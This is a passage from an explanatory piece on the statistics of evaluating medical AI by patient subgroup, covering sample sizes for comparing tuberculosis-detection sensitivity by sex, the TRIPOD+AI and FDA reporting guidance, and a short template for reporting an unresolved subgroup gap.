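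Walston and colleagues also estimated how many patients a tuberculosis detection study would need to compare men and women. For a sensitivity near 90% and an interval of ±5 points, they calculated 139 patients with tuberculosis of each sex, or about 2,800 patients in total at a prevalence of 10%. They suspect that 14 of 21 published datasets are too small. Even this target is modest, because it only sets the precision of each sex's sensitivity. With 139 tuberculosis patients of each sex, the minimum detectable gap in sensitivity is about 12 points.

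Reporting guidelines could close some of these gaps. TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for studies of prediction models, recommends that authors justify their sample size and report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic groups. It does not set a minimum number of patients per group. Matos and colleagues write that TRIPOD+AI and two related sets of recommendations treat fairness "with caution and minimal specificity".

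In January 2025, the US FDA published draft guidance recommending that companies report the performance of AI-enabled devices by subgroup. FDA guidance is not binding. Walston and colleagues point out that FDA authorisation or a European CE mark shows that a product works for its intended use, but not that it is safe and unbiased for particular groups of patients.

Reporting an unresolved group takes little space. For the running example, three sentences would be enough: "Sensitivity was 5 of 6 (83%) in group B and 43 of 54 (80%) in group A. The gap was +4 points (95% interval −37 to +22). The minimum detectable gap was 53 points, and the comparison is unresolved at a margin of 10 points."
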